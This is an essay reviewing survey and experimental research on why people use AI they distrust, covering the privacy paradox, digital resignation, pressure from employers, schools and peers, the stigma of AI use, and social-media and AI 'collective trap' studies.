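Larger bodies of evidence suggest that privacy concerns do affect behaviour, but only slightly. A meta-analysis of 166 studies by Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar (2017) found that people who were more concerned about privacy used online services less, shared less information and took more protective measures. But concern did not predict whether they used social networks, which is consistent with the paradox. Dienlin, Masur and Trepte (2023) interviewed 1,403 people in Germany three times, six months apart. People shared slightly less if they were more concerned than others, and also when they were more concerned than usual. Their concern did not predict how much they shared six months later.

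These studies mostly rely on people's own reports of what they do. *Data Privacy and Digital Demand* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) instead matched survey answers to the records of Alipay, a Chinese payment app with more than 900 million users. Alipay hosts small apps called mini-programs, for things like hiring a bicycle or ordering food. To use one, a person must agree to share certain data with it, from a nickname to a national ID number or credit score.

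In July 2020, 10,875 mini-program users answered the survey. Of these, 46% were very concerned that sharing information with mini-programs might harm them, 39% were concerned and 15% were not concerned. Over the next 17 months, the two concerned groups agreed to share data with slightly more mini-programs than the unconcerned group. The table gives the averages. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the share of newly visited mini-programs that people declined to share data with.

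| Stated concern | New mini-programs visited | Agreed to share data with | Share declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not concerned | 27.8 | 22.5 | 19% |
| Concerned | 32.8 | 24.6 | 25% |
| Very concerned | 33.4 | 23.8 | 29% |

The last column suggests that people acted on their privacy concerns, although Chen and colleagues say the totals confirm the privacy paradox. Very concerned users declined to share data about 50% more often than unconcerned users, but they still shared with more mini-programs because they tried more of them. The pattern was the same in the year before the survey, when the rates of declining were 22%, 26% and 31%, from the least to the most concerned group. Concerned users were also more likely to withdraw permissions they had already given, and very concerned users were more likely to have changed Alipay's default privacy settings.

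The researchers explain the totals with a simple model in which a person shares data when the benefit to her, *b*, exceeds the privacy cost, *c*. A user with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 has a net benefit of 2, and so does a user with a benefit of 6 and a cost of 4. Both share, even though the second worries four times as much. The same would happen across a whole population if people who worry more also get more from the services. Usage records suggest that they do, since very concerned people used each mini-program on about 27% more days a month than unconcerned people.

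Heavy use may create concern because it leaves more data for someone to leak or misuse. In January 2018, Alipay users discovered that a box consenting to a credit-scoring service was ticked by default in their annual report. The news spread quickly on social media, and the company apologised and removed the box the same day. For a short time, heavy users of Alipay's mini-programs withdrew permissions at a higher rate than light users. Similarly, Americans who say they know a great deal about AI trust its information more than others do but are also more worried.

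The Alipay study has a few weaknesses. Only 14,250 of the 2.5 million people who received the survey completed it, and they were more active than typical users. The study also excluded people whose worries had kept them off Alipay. Users could only accept or refuse the terms as a whole, so the records can't show how many people would have chosen a version that asked for less data. Among concerned users, 64% said they had to share personal data in exchange for digital services despite their worries. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence of a trade-off, but "have to" could also suggest that people felt they had little choice.

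### Whether a small decision can measure a general value

Solove argues that people express a general view when they say they value privacy, but judge one risk in one situation when they give an address to a shop, so there is no paradox to explain. He imagines someone who tells an online bookshop the name of her favourite book for a $1 discount. Her choice shows only that telling this shop seemed safe enough for $1, not that she values privacy, or even the privacy of that one fact, at $1. She would probably refuse if the book attacked her employer and the information would go to her boss.

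He adds that people can value a right without using it, just as someone who doesn't vote may still value the right to vote. Privacy law can also make people look careless, because sharing data is safer when the law protects them. The German shoppers who revealed their income for a euro were dealing with shops bound by European data rules. They might have asked for more without those rules, so it would be a mistake to treat the low price as a reason to repeal the rules.

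The Alipay survey supports the distinction between general and specific concerns. In it, 93% of users were very concerned about privacy in digital services generally, but 46% were very concerned about sharing data with mini-programs. Solove also cites a study of social media profiles in which many people listed their politics, religion and sexual orientation. Men's odds of giving a phone number were three times women's, which suggests that women were guarding against the specific risk of unwanted contact.

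The MIT experiment is a harder test for Solove because its questions were quite specific. Students rated the importance of tracking by three groups, then chose among wallets that differed in how easily those groups could track them. Psychologists recommend measuring attitudes that closely match the act being studied, and these ratings came close. Yet they made no difference to how much the order of the list swayed students. The ratings didn't require students to weigh one kind of privacy against another or against convenience. That could explain why a student worried about government tracking still chose a bank-like wallet, but not why she was more likely to choose one when it was listed first, since a wallet's position in the list doesn't affect its risks.

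Solove accepts that people often make snap judgements about risk based on whatever is on their minds. His argument is therefore more convincing as a warning against inferring values from choices than as a claim that the choices are sensible. Other MIT results fit his argument better. A student's view on who should track her payments is weak evidence of whether she would name her friends, and the passage on encryption may have led students to underestimate the risk.

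His argument also limits what surveys can show. If accepting a $1 discount can't reveal how much someone values privacy, neither can ticking a box marked "very concerned". Ticking the box requires no sacrifice, so it doesn't show what the person would give up for privacy. Solove agrees that neither attitudes nor behaviour can establish the value of privacy, which he thinks depends on what it does for democracy and individual wellbeing.

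### What carries over to AI

These experiments cover only part of the gap between AI use and trust. They are about what happens to people's data, while Quinnipiac asked whether people trust AI's information to be accurate.

The findings about defaults and uncertainty probably carry over to chatbot privacy. Chatbots come with settings that many people may never open, and a user who leaves her conversations available for training may not have thought about it. She may also be less certain about the risks than the shoppers in Pittsburgh were. They knew that a named card would record what they bought with it, while someone starting to use a chatbot can't know what she will tell it over the next year.

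AI's benefits may be much larger than the rewards in these experiments, so people's decisions to use it may reveal less about how much they value privacy. A shopper who swaps her anonymous card for one worth $2 more shows that she values the anonymity at less than $2, at least in that situation. If a chatbot saves an office worker ten hours a month, each worth $20 to her, her use shows only that she values the lost privacy at less than $200 a month. She could value privacy far more than the shopper does and still use the chatbot. Researchers could learn more by offering the same chatbot with and without stored records at different prices, but the results would probably depend on which version people had first, as they did with the gift cards.

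AI also differs in who bears the harm. In most privacy experiments, the person who shares the data bears the risk, though the MIT students who named their friends are an exception. Many of the harms people fear from AI, such as lost jobs, would fall largely on others or arise from everyone's use combined. Suppose AI gives each of 100 million workers convenience worth $300 a year, but costs each of them $1,000 in lost wages if they all use it. They would all be better off if nobody used it. But if the losses grow in proportion to the number of users, a worker who quits alone gives up $300 and reduces her own loss by only a thousandth of a cent. She would have reason to keep using AI even if she felt no temptation and knew exactly what would happen to her data.

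## Interviews and surveys on resignation

A worker who keeps using AI because stopping on their own would change almost nothing may still wish it would go away. Many people seem to feel similarly about companies collecting their personal data, and researchers have been measuring this *digital resignation* since 2015.

### Two statements and a supermarket

*The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) reports a telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users. Most did not consider discounts and better service a fair exchange for their data, though marketers often say that people do. 91% disagreed that a discount makes it fair for companies to collect information about them without their knowledge. Only 21% considered such exchanges fair on average across three questions.

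Interviewers also read out two statements about control, mixed in with four others so that people wouldn't notice the connection. Of those surveyed, 84% agreed that they want control over what marketers can learn about them online, and 65% agreed that they had come to accept having little control over it. The researchers counted the 58% who agreed with both as resigned. But if the two answers were unrelated, about 55% (0.84 × 0.65) would still have agreed with both, so the 58% mostly reflects how many people agreed with each statement separately.

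Turow and colleagues then asked respondents whether they would let their usual supermarket record all their grocery purchases in return for discounts, and 43% said yes. Of those who accepted, 57% were resigned and 32% considered such exchanges fair. Turow and colleagues concluded that people who give up data are more likely to do so while resigned than because they have weighed the benefits and drawbacks. However, resigned people were no more likely than others to accept. The published figures imply that about 42% of them accepted, compared with 44% of other people. Among people who considered such exchanges fair, about 66% accepted, compared with 37% of those who didn't.

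This doesn't rule out resignation, because the two statements were about marketers online and the offer came from a grocery shop. Someone can feel powerless against online tracking and still turn down a loyalty card. But more than half of the people who accepted the offer refused it once the interviewer told them what the supermarket would infer from their groceries. Acceptance fell to 21% if it would infer the health of someone in the family, and to 19% if it would infer the shopper's race or ethnicity. Those who changed their minds seem to have thought that refusing would make a difference, since people convinced that companies will learn these things anyway would gain nothing by refusing.

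The survey included 13 true-or-false statements about marketing and the law, and half the sample got six or fewer right. The higher people scored, the more likely they were to be resigned, possibly because someone who wrongly believes the law protects her has less cause to feel powerless. Better-informed people were also willing to give the supermarket more data, and this rise was steeper among those who weren't resigned. The steeper rise fits the trade-off explanation better, since these people knew what companies do and didn't feel helpless about it.

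Resignation seems to have grown since 2015. For *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,014 adults in 2022 and found that 80% said they had little control over what marketers can learn about them online. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* puts the resigned share at 74%, up from 58% in 2015. Part of the rise may come from a change of method, because nearly everyone answered the later survey online rather than by telephone. Facebook funded the later survey with an unrestricted grant, though the results are unfavorable to companies like Facebook.

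### Whether companies cultivate resignation

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, argue that resignation is a rational response to surveillance and that companies' routine practices encourage it. Route Fifty's *Why people don’t demand data privacy* (2025) cites their work in arguing that companies often design opt-outs to be confusing and inconvenient, which discourages people from trying. Even reading every privacy policy one comes across online would take 25 days a year, according to an estimate that Turow and colleagues cite.

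Suppose a user values the privacy of her chatbot conversations at $20 and the time it takes to opt out of data collection at $5. If she thinks the opt-out has a one-in-ten chance of working, it is worth $2 to her, so she doesn't bother. If she thought it had an even chance, it would be worth $10 and she would do it. A company could therefore keep her data by letting her doubt that the opt-out works. It could also make opting out take more than $20 worth of her time, so that she wouldn't do it even if she were sure it worked. She would then be making a trade-off rather than acting out of resignation, though the company would have decided how long opting out takes.

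There is less evidence that companies cause resignation than that they gain from it. Experiments with cookie banners show that hiding an option changes what people choose, but not that it makes them feel helpless. Some practices reassure people. In the 2015 survey, 58% wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy won't share their information without permission. Companies may also not be the only cause. *Inequalities in Privacy Cynicism*, a 2024 article, also considers interpersonal, cultural, economic and political constraints on what users can do.

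### Resignation as an excuse

*Privacy cynicism* (Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini, 2016) describes a related attitude. Cynical users mistrust online services, are unsure what the services do with their data and feel powerless to influence them, so protecting themselves seems futile. The researchers see this as a way of coping, since deciding that protection is useless makes it less uncomfortable to use a service one mistrusts.

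The researchers drew on focus groups with 96 internet users in Berlin and Frankfurt in 2014, and on ten-day online discussions. One participant said that hiding one's digital traces would mean becoming "some kind of dropout living in the mountains". Another, who worked with computers, thought that only inexperienced people could believe their data was safe, and that encrypting everything was too much effort. The researchers had expected cynicism mainly among people with few technical skills, but heard it from skilled users too. They selected remarks that matched their idea of cynicism, so the groups can't show how common it is. Grant (2021), in *Data Capitalism and the User*, summarises a later study by the same team in which German users did not consider privacy protection entirely futile.

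Draper and Turow argue that people give up their data because they feel powerless, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues argue that people want the service and feeling powerless helps them justify using it. If Hoffmann and colleagues are right, some people who say that resistance is useless would not resist even if it worked, because they would lose the service or have to make an effort. People who would resist if it worked could make the same complaint in an interview.

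### Feeling little control over AI

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults. Of these, 57% felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, 30% felt they had some, and 13% felt they had more than that. 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55% in 2024. Another 17% were comfortable with the control they had, and 21% weren't sure.

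Under the 2015 definition, a person would be resigned about AI if she felt she had little control and wanted more. Between 18% (57 + 61 − 100) and 57% of adults fit that description. If the two answers were unrelated, about 35% would.

People can want more control over AI without wanting to be rid of it. In the same survey, 73% were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks, so at least 34% of adults wanted more control and were also willing to accept some help. YouGov heard similar views in April 2026, when an AI interviewer asked more than 1,100 Americans what they would tell the leaders of AI companies. People were open to using AI more if it stayed optional. One man wanted to be able to opt out of training, delete his data easily, and choose when the AI acts and when it only makes suggestions.

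Resignation was not among the 13 themes YouGov identified. But the participants had volunteered to talk to an AI about AI, and the question invited them to imagine that its makers were listening. People who think speaking up is pointless might well have stayed away. Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff describe young people who experience AI as inevitable and overpowering, and who sound much closer to resigned.

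Someone who thinks AI is inevitable is resigned to it only if she also dislikes what is coming. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that people say by huge margins that AI is transforming life as we know it, but voters are split on whether it will be more helpful (42%) or more harmful (39%). Workers seem gloomier. Common Dreams reports on a survey by Ipsos and the progressive think tank Groundwork Collaborative in which workers were, in the think tank's words, "bracing for the impacts of AI rather than embracing them". Workers who are bracing for these impacts evidently expect them, but the finding doesn't show whether they would stop using AI if they could.

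### Who stays away from chatbots, and why

About half of American adults don't use chatbots. This is some evidence against resignation as the explanation for most chatbot use, because if it were, many people who object to chatbots should feel that they have to use them anyway. Gottfried and colleagues asked the non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason | Not a reason |
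|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% | 20% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% | 23% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 44% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% | 85% |

Among adults who don't use chatbots, 54% (about 28% of all adults) say concern about personal information is a major reason. They aren't resigned about chatbots, because they have acted on that concern by not using them. Few non-users expect to start soon.

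This is weaker evidence against resignation than it looks, because people can easily refuse something they don't want. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% of non-users, so at most 40% can have stayed away mainly over privacy without also lacking interest, and the true share may be much lower. The fact that some people can do without chatbots also doesn't show whether current users feel free to stop.

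Of those users, 25% enjoy chatbots "not too much" or "not at all", or about 12% of all adults. Resigned users may be more common in this group, but people whose jobs require AI may be too. Others may find chatbots useful but dull. Some worried users do cut back, including a few whom Cao and colleagues interviewed.

### AI that people can't easily leave

Some people who don't use chatbots still interact with AI regularly. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 66% of adults said they interact with AI at least several times a week, and 51% don't use chatbots. At least 17% must therefore interact with AI that often without using chatbots. Some of them may be reading the AI summaries that search engines show by default.

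AI that other people use is even harder to avoid. In the same survey, 18% of adults said they have a doorbell with AI, which may recognise visitors who didn't choose to use it. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may also have a doctor who uses AI. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used* reports that many adults feel they have little or no say over AI in their healthcare and would like more. Quitting chatbots wouldn't give them that say or remove the wider worry about data, since 71% of adults expect AI to make their personal information less secure and only 3% expect it to become more secure.

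Resignation is therefore a more plausible explanation of how people live with built-in AI, or with AI that others use on them, than of why they open ChatGPT. But it explains less of the gap between use and trust in these cases. A patient whose doctor runs her scan through an AI system hasn't chosen to use AI, so her involvement is no evidence of what she wants, and a company would be wrong to count her as a satisfied user.

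### What a question about control can't separate

People who tell a pollster that they have little control over AI can mean different things. One may want to turn it off and think she can't, another may have weighed the benefits and accepted it, and a third may not care. Asking whether they want more control helps distinguish them, but people can say yes without giving anything up, and even someone who is content with AI might like better settings. The 2015 wording is also ambiguous, because people who have "come to accept" something may have given up or may no longer mind it.

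An experiment could separate these attitudes by giving people a way out and varying whether they have reason to believe in it. Suppose an email service has built-in AI that reads users' messages. Researchers randomly divide its users into three groups. The first gets an ordinary off switch. The second gets the same switch with a report from an independent auditor confirming that it works. The third gets the switch and the report, but its AI starts off. The attitudes should then lead to different choices:

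| User's attitude | Ordinary switch | Switch with proof | Switch with proof, AI off at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigned | Leaves AI on | Turns it off | Leaves it off |
| Accepting | Leaves AI on | Leaves it on | Turns it on |
| Indifferent | Leaves AI on | Leaves it on | Leaves it off |

Suppose 10% of the first group turn the AI off, compared with 25% of the second group, and 60% of the third group leave it off. Then about 15% of users are resigned, since they leave only when they have reason to believe that leaving will work. Another 35% keep whichever setting they are given, 40% want the AI on, and the remaining 10% would leave with any switch. Usage records from the first group alone would make everyone except that last 10% look like willing users.

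All three groups would need the same information about what the AI does with their messages. Otherwise the auditor's report might alarm people as well as convince them. The researchers should also use personal accounts, because an employee might leave the AI on to please her manager. They could ask everyone beforehand whether opting out is pointless. Users who said yes and then kept the AI on despite the proof would fit the theory of privacy cynicism better than the theory of resignation. Asking again afterwards would test part of Draper and Turow's argument, since a switch that people believe in should make them feel less helpless.

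A clinic could randomly let some patients decide whether their doctor uses AI. If most of those who had asked for more say then agreed to its use, they may have wanted the right to refuse AI more than they wanted to avoid it.

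## Studies of pressure from employers, schools and other users

A right to refuse AI is worth less to someone who would be worse off for refusing. An employee who refuses may disappoint her manager, and a student may fall behind classmates who use a chatbot to do the reading. If such pressure explains much of AI use, usage records partly measure what employers, schools and other users want.

### Employers

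In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job requires AI, which is too few to account for all the use of AI at work. Associated Press' *Many US workers avoid AI amid ethical, job security concerns* (2026) describes a Gallup poll from February 2026 in which about 30% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a week, about 20% used it less often, and about half used it once a year or never. Even if everyone whose job requires AI were in the half who use it more than once a year, roughly 19% of employees would be using it without being required to. This estimate is rough because it combines two surveys taken months apart.

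Many workers turn down AI that their employer offers, so they evidently can still refuse. Among those who have AI tools at work and don't use them, 46% said they prefer to keep working the way they do now. About four in ten said they were ethically opposed to AI, and similar shares were worried about data privacy or doubted that AI could help with their work. Others refuse AI only for some tasks. A contract administrator in Maryland uses it every week for mundane work but makes her own slides, a skill she said had taken her time to develop.

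Managers seem to get more out of AI than the people they manage. About seven in ten leaders who use it said it had made them more efficient, compared with just over half of individual contributors. Managers who judge AI by their own experience could easily press it on staff who gain little from it. Fear of losing their jobs may add to the pressure, because it gives workers a reason to be seen using AI whether or not it helps them. At companies that have adopted AI, 23% of workers think their job is at least somewhat likely to disappear within five years, compared with 18% of all workers.

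NORC found that the share of Americans using AI daily at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, only slightly more than the rise in daily personal use. If employers were the main force behind the spread of AI, use at work should have grown much faster than use at home. This is weak evidence against that explanation, since people may pick up the habit at work and take it home.

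Software developers are the clearest case of a profession that uses AI more while trusting it less. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of about 49,000 developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI's output fell from 43% to 33% (The Decoder, *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*), and the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46% (Tech Brew, 2025). At least 30% of respondents (84 + 46 − 100) must therefore have distrusted AI's accuracy while using it or planning to. Our World in Data points out that the sample wasn't random, because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow's website are more likely to see the survey.

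Use has kept growing since. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash*, a smaller survey from April 2026, 37% of respondents used AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, at work every day, up from 14% in 2025. Stack Overflow attributes much of the increase to support from executives, and suggests that academic researchers use agents less (28% daily) partly because nobody sets them productivity goals. The other figures don't fit this explanation well. Students, who have no such goals either, use agents almost as much as developers (38% against 40%), and senior executives, who have the fewest people above them to apply pressure, are among the heaviest users (50%).

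Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) found that developers' top barrier to learning with AI was lack of trust in the results, cited by 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users. Only 1% relied on AI alone, and 58% combined it with technical documentation. Combining sources looks more like a rational trade-off than giving in to pressure from an employer, although a developer could be doing both.

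### Schools

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) surveyed more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29 for the Walton Family Foundation. It found that 52% of school students expect to need AI if they study after high school, up from 47% a year earlier, and 48% expect to need it in their future jobs. Students who believe this have a reason to use AI now even if they dislike it. But eight in ten of the young people surveyed thought it at least somewhat likely that AI designed to complete tasks faster will make learning harder.

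So far the expectation hasn't led to more use. About half of the age group uses AI at least weekly, much the same as in 2025, even though the share of students with access from school computers rose from 36% to 49%. Over the same year the share who said AI makes them excited fell from 36% to 22%. The pressure can't be very strong if it grows while use stays level, unless it is preventing a drop in use as enthusiasm fades.

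Schools don't appear to push AI hard either. The share of students whose school has rules on AI rose from 51% to 74%, and 65% of those students are allowed to use it for schoolwork at least some of the time. So about 48% of all students (0.74 × 0.65) attend a school with a policy that permits AI, and only 28% say their school provides AI tools for schoolwork. Permitting AI doesn't require students to use it, but it can still create pressure, because a student who would rather write her own essays now competes with classmates who are allowed to use AI for theirs.

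### Pressure to hide AI use

Colleagues can also make people reluctant to use AI, or at least to admit using it. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Jessica Reif, a doctoral student at Duke University, began studying this after employees at several organisations told her they hesitated to use generative AI because of how it would look rather than because of its output.

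*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. People expected others to think less of their competence and motivation if they used AI at work, and they were right. An earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), reports that participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier, less diligent and less competent than employees who got help elsewhere or had none. In a hiring task with money at stake, people who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire candidates who did.

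Professionals also judge people who use AI more harshly for identical work. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 1,026 engineers reviewed the same piece of code. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. The penalty may be larger still for personal tasks. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) found that people disapproved of using AI far more for social tasks than for practical ones such as coding or scheduling, because they took it as a sign that the user cared less.

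Many young workers are suspicious of AI too. In the Gallup survey, 48% of employed people aged 14 to 29 said the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits, up from 37% in 2025, while 15% said the benefits outweigh the risks. When asked about trust, 69% said they would put more trust in work done without AI, and 28% in work done with its help. An employee whose boss wants AI but whose colleagues look down on it can avoid the conflict by using it without saying so.

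If people also hide their AI use from researchers, surveys undercount it. An experiment in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) gives limited evidence of how much. After participants wrote descriptions, 13 of 208 said they had used something like ChatGPT to help. The researchers then offered $1 to anyone who correctly predicted whether detection software would classify any of their descriptions as AI-generated. Twenty-nine people predicted that it would, including 10 of the 13 who had reported using AI. The other 19 had denied using it. Some of them had presumably hidden their use, but others may have written every word themselves and doubted the software's accuracy.

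If people under-report their use of AI, the gap between use and trust is wider than polls suggest, because some who say they neither use nor trust it do use it. Stigma could also make the gap look wider than it is, if people who are happy with AI tell pollsters they distrust it because that sounds more responsible. Anonymous surveys reduce both problems. Fear of judgement doesn't seem to keep many people from using chatbots altogether, since only 3% of non-users in Pew's February survey called it a major reason for not using them.

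The stigma may not last. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how people react to co-workers' AI-assisted performance, argues that using AI reveals less about a person once it is standard practice. The hiring result also suggests the stigma may fade, because the penalty came from people who didn't use AI, and their number is falling.

### What it costs to leave alone, and what it is worth to leave together

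Pressure from other users is the hardest kind to see in usage records, because no one gives an order and each person would truthfully say she chose the product. Economists have measured this kind of pressure on social media by asking people to put a price on leaving an app by themselves and on having everyone leave at once.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) recruited American college students in the summer of 2023 for *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. Their main analysis covers 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users and some non-users. After a practice round, each user answered three sets of questions about going four weeks without the app.

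In the first, a student chose between keeping her account and deactivating it for money, while everyone else carried on as usual. If she refused $100, the next offer was higher, and if she accepted, it was lower, until the researchers knew her price to within $20. A computer would later draw an offer at random, and she could receive it only if her answers showed she would accept it, so she gained nothing by exaggerating. On average, users wanted $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram.

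The second set of questions asked for a student's price to leave if the researchers were also paying all the other participating students at her university to leave. The averages fell to $39 and $37, which makes sense, since an app is less useful when fewer friends are on it.

In the third, the student decided whether all participating students, herself included, would deactivate their accounts, with the researchers paying the others whatever they required. She could ask for money to choose deactivation or give up money to get it. Users would on average have *paid* $24 to shut down TikTok on their campus for four weeks, and $6 to shut down Instagram. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's presence.

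When a student sets a price for leaving TikTok by herself, she compares being on it with being the one person who isn't, a situation that TikTok's popularity has created. The average answer to the first question, $55 a month, therefore doesn't show how much better off TikTok makes its users. In the notation of Bursztyn and colleagues, *u*(1, *X*) is a student's wellbeing as a user when a share *X* of other people use the app, and *u*(0, *X*) is her wellbeing as a non-user. Her wellbeing when nobody uses it, *u*(0, 0), is defined as zero. The first question measures *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*), which is $55, and the third measures *u*(1, *X*) alone, which is −$24. So *u*(0, *X*) is −$79, which means that being left out costs the average TikTok user $79.

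Adding the answer to the second question gives all four outcomes for the average user, in dollars per four weeks:

| | Others stay on TikTok | Others leave |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | −$24 | +$39 |
| She leaves | −$79 | $0 |

She is better off staying whatever the others do. But if everyone reasons this way, they each end up at −$24, when they could have had $0 by leaving together. This prisoner's dilemma is what makes the app a collective trap. The figures are approximate because they are averages, and because "others leave" in the table means that every other user has left, whereas the researchers told students to expect that about 90% of those asked would comply.

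Non-users' answers support this account. *Product market traps in social media*, a later brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that 83% of the students who didn't use TikTok would pay something for the others to stop using it. When the researchers asked users who wished an app didn't exist why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out, given by 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram.

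Students might have disliked technology companies, or other people staring at their phones, enough to pay to see less of either. To check this, the researchers ran the same experiment on map apps, and users put a high positive value on the product's existence. That makes a general dislike of technology unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a dislike of other people's phone use, since someone can be irritated by a friend who scrolls through TikTok over dinner but not mind when he looks up the way home.

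There are other reasons for caution. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those most attached to the apps probably declined, though 39% of the people who declined the Instagram study still said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The campus-wide shutdown also depended on recruiting two-thirds of a university's students, which was difficult. Participants in the Instagram survey put its chances at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely valued the app's presence less. When asked directly, without money at stake, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, far fewer than the 60% who would pay for a shutdown. Some users may want a month's break on one campus without wanting TikTok to end, so "trapped" may be too strong a word for them.

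Habit may also raise the amount people would need to be paid to leave a platform on their own. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen users to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left reported greater wellbeing, used Facebook less after the experiment ended, and valued it less than before. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song found that people cut their phone use substantially when they could set their own limits in advance, and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

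A phone timer can help someone who uses an app because of weak self-control, but not someone in a collective trap, because it would only cut her off while her friends kept using the app. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people with perfect self-control can also fall into such a trap.

### What users would want for giving up AI

Economists have also put a price on AI, but so far mainly using the first of the three questions. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools such as ChatGPT for one month for a randomly chosen sum from $1 to $500. The researchers used the share who refused each sum to estimate how much users would need on average.

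| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed for a month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Payment that half of users would accept | about $3 | about $11 |
| Estimated users, in millions | 99 | 115 |
| Value to all users for a year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row multiplies the average by the number of users and by twelve to give an annual total. Like earlier estimates, it is large. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article in which Collis and Brynjolfsson put the consumer surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion that four leading AI companies earned from generative AI in the United States.

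Many people say they would miss these tools much less than the $124.50 average suggests. Half of users would give up AI for a month for the price of a sandwich, and in earlier results that Collis presented, 44% would have done so for $1. The average is higher partly because about 12% of users refused even $500, and they account for at least $60 of it (0.12 × $500).

These small sums are evidence against pressure, at least for the typical user. Someone who would lose her job or fail a course without AI wouldn't give it up for $11. Using AI for work raises the median sum by only about $9 after adjusting for other differences, compared with $37 for using it regularly. Some of the people who refused every offer may still be under heavy pressure, but their answers look the same as those of people who simply love the product.

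The offers were hypothetical, so no one had to go a month without a chatbot, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the answers. They also asked what people would need to be paid, which tends to produce much higher figures than asking what they would pay, as the gift-card experiment showed with privacy. The estimate could also be too low, because they capped each person's value at $500 and people may not have thought of the AI built into search engines and customer service.

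A bigger problem for judging what the public wants is that the estimate assumes everyone else keeps using AI. In the TikTok study, multiplying the $55 from the first question by the number of users would have suggested a huge benefit, even though the average user would pay to have everyone stop using the app. The $172 billion could contain the same error. If AI harms people who don't use it, for instance by raising the standard their work has to meet, part of that sum reflects users' wish to avoid falling behind. If non-users benefit, for instance from medical discoveries, the figure is too low. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study is not a full welfare analysis and list the loss or gain of expertise among the effects it leaves out.

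### Whether AI is a collective trap

The closest test so far concerns AI for schoolwork. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium subscription to a leading AI model, worth $60, for their child's education. Each parent gave four answers, assuming in turn that 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of other teenagers in their state use AI. One parent in a hundred would receive either the subscription or money, depending on their answer for the percentage closest to the real one.

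Parents offered about $11 more when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did, an increase of more than 60%. They seem to have cared more about keeping their child from falling behind than about helping them get ahead, since a tool gives a bigger advantage when few rivals have it.

The researchers also told about half of the 993 parents in the main experiment about a study in which high school students who had used GPT scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when tested without it. These parents came to believe that AI damages such skills, but they offered as much for the subscription as parents who had read only about AI's benefits. However, 57% of them said they would prefer that no student could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

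In follow-up experiments, hearing that more teenagers use AI didn't change how good parents thought it was or how many wanted it banned, so taking popularity as a sign of quality probably doesn't explain why parents paid more when use was common. When the researchers asked parents who supported a ban why they let their own child use AI, the most common kind of answer, from about 20%, was that the child would otherwise fall behind.

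This is good evidence that peer use raises demand and that many parents would rather live without the competition. It shows a trap less clearly than the TikTok experiment did, because parents could answer yes to the yes-or-no question about a ban without giving anything up. A parent who had just read about falling test scores may also have felt that yes was the responsible answer. The respondents were parents, not the teenagers who would use the tool, and half of those who tried to take part had to drop out after failing a question about how the payment worked.

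People could also get stuck using AI because switching to it ruins the alternative. *Braess's paradox of generative AI* (2025) models a choice between a chatbot and an online forum that becomes more useful as more people use it, and proves that users can end up worse off than if the chatbot had never existed. As an illustration, suppose a busy forum is worth 10 to each programmer and a new chatbot, trained on the forum's answers, is worth 11. Everyone switches, so the forum stops producing new answers for the chatbot to learn from, and the chatbot's value drops to 6. Nobody goes back, because an empty forum is worth nothing. Each programmer chose the better option at every step but ended up 4 worse off than before the chatbot. The proof shows only that this can happen, and a chatbot that keeps improving by other means would avoid it.

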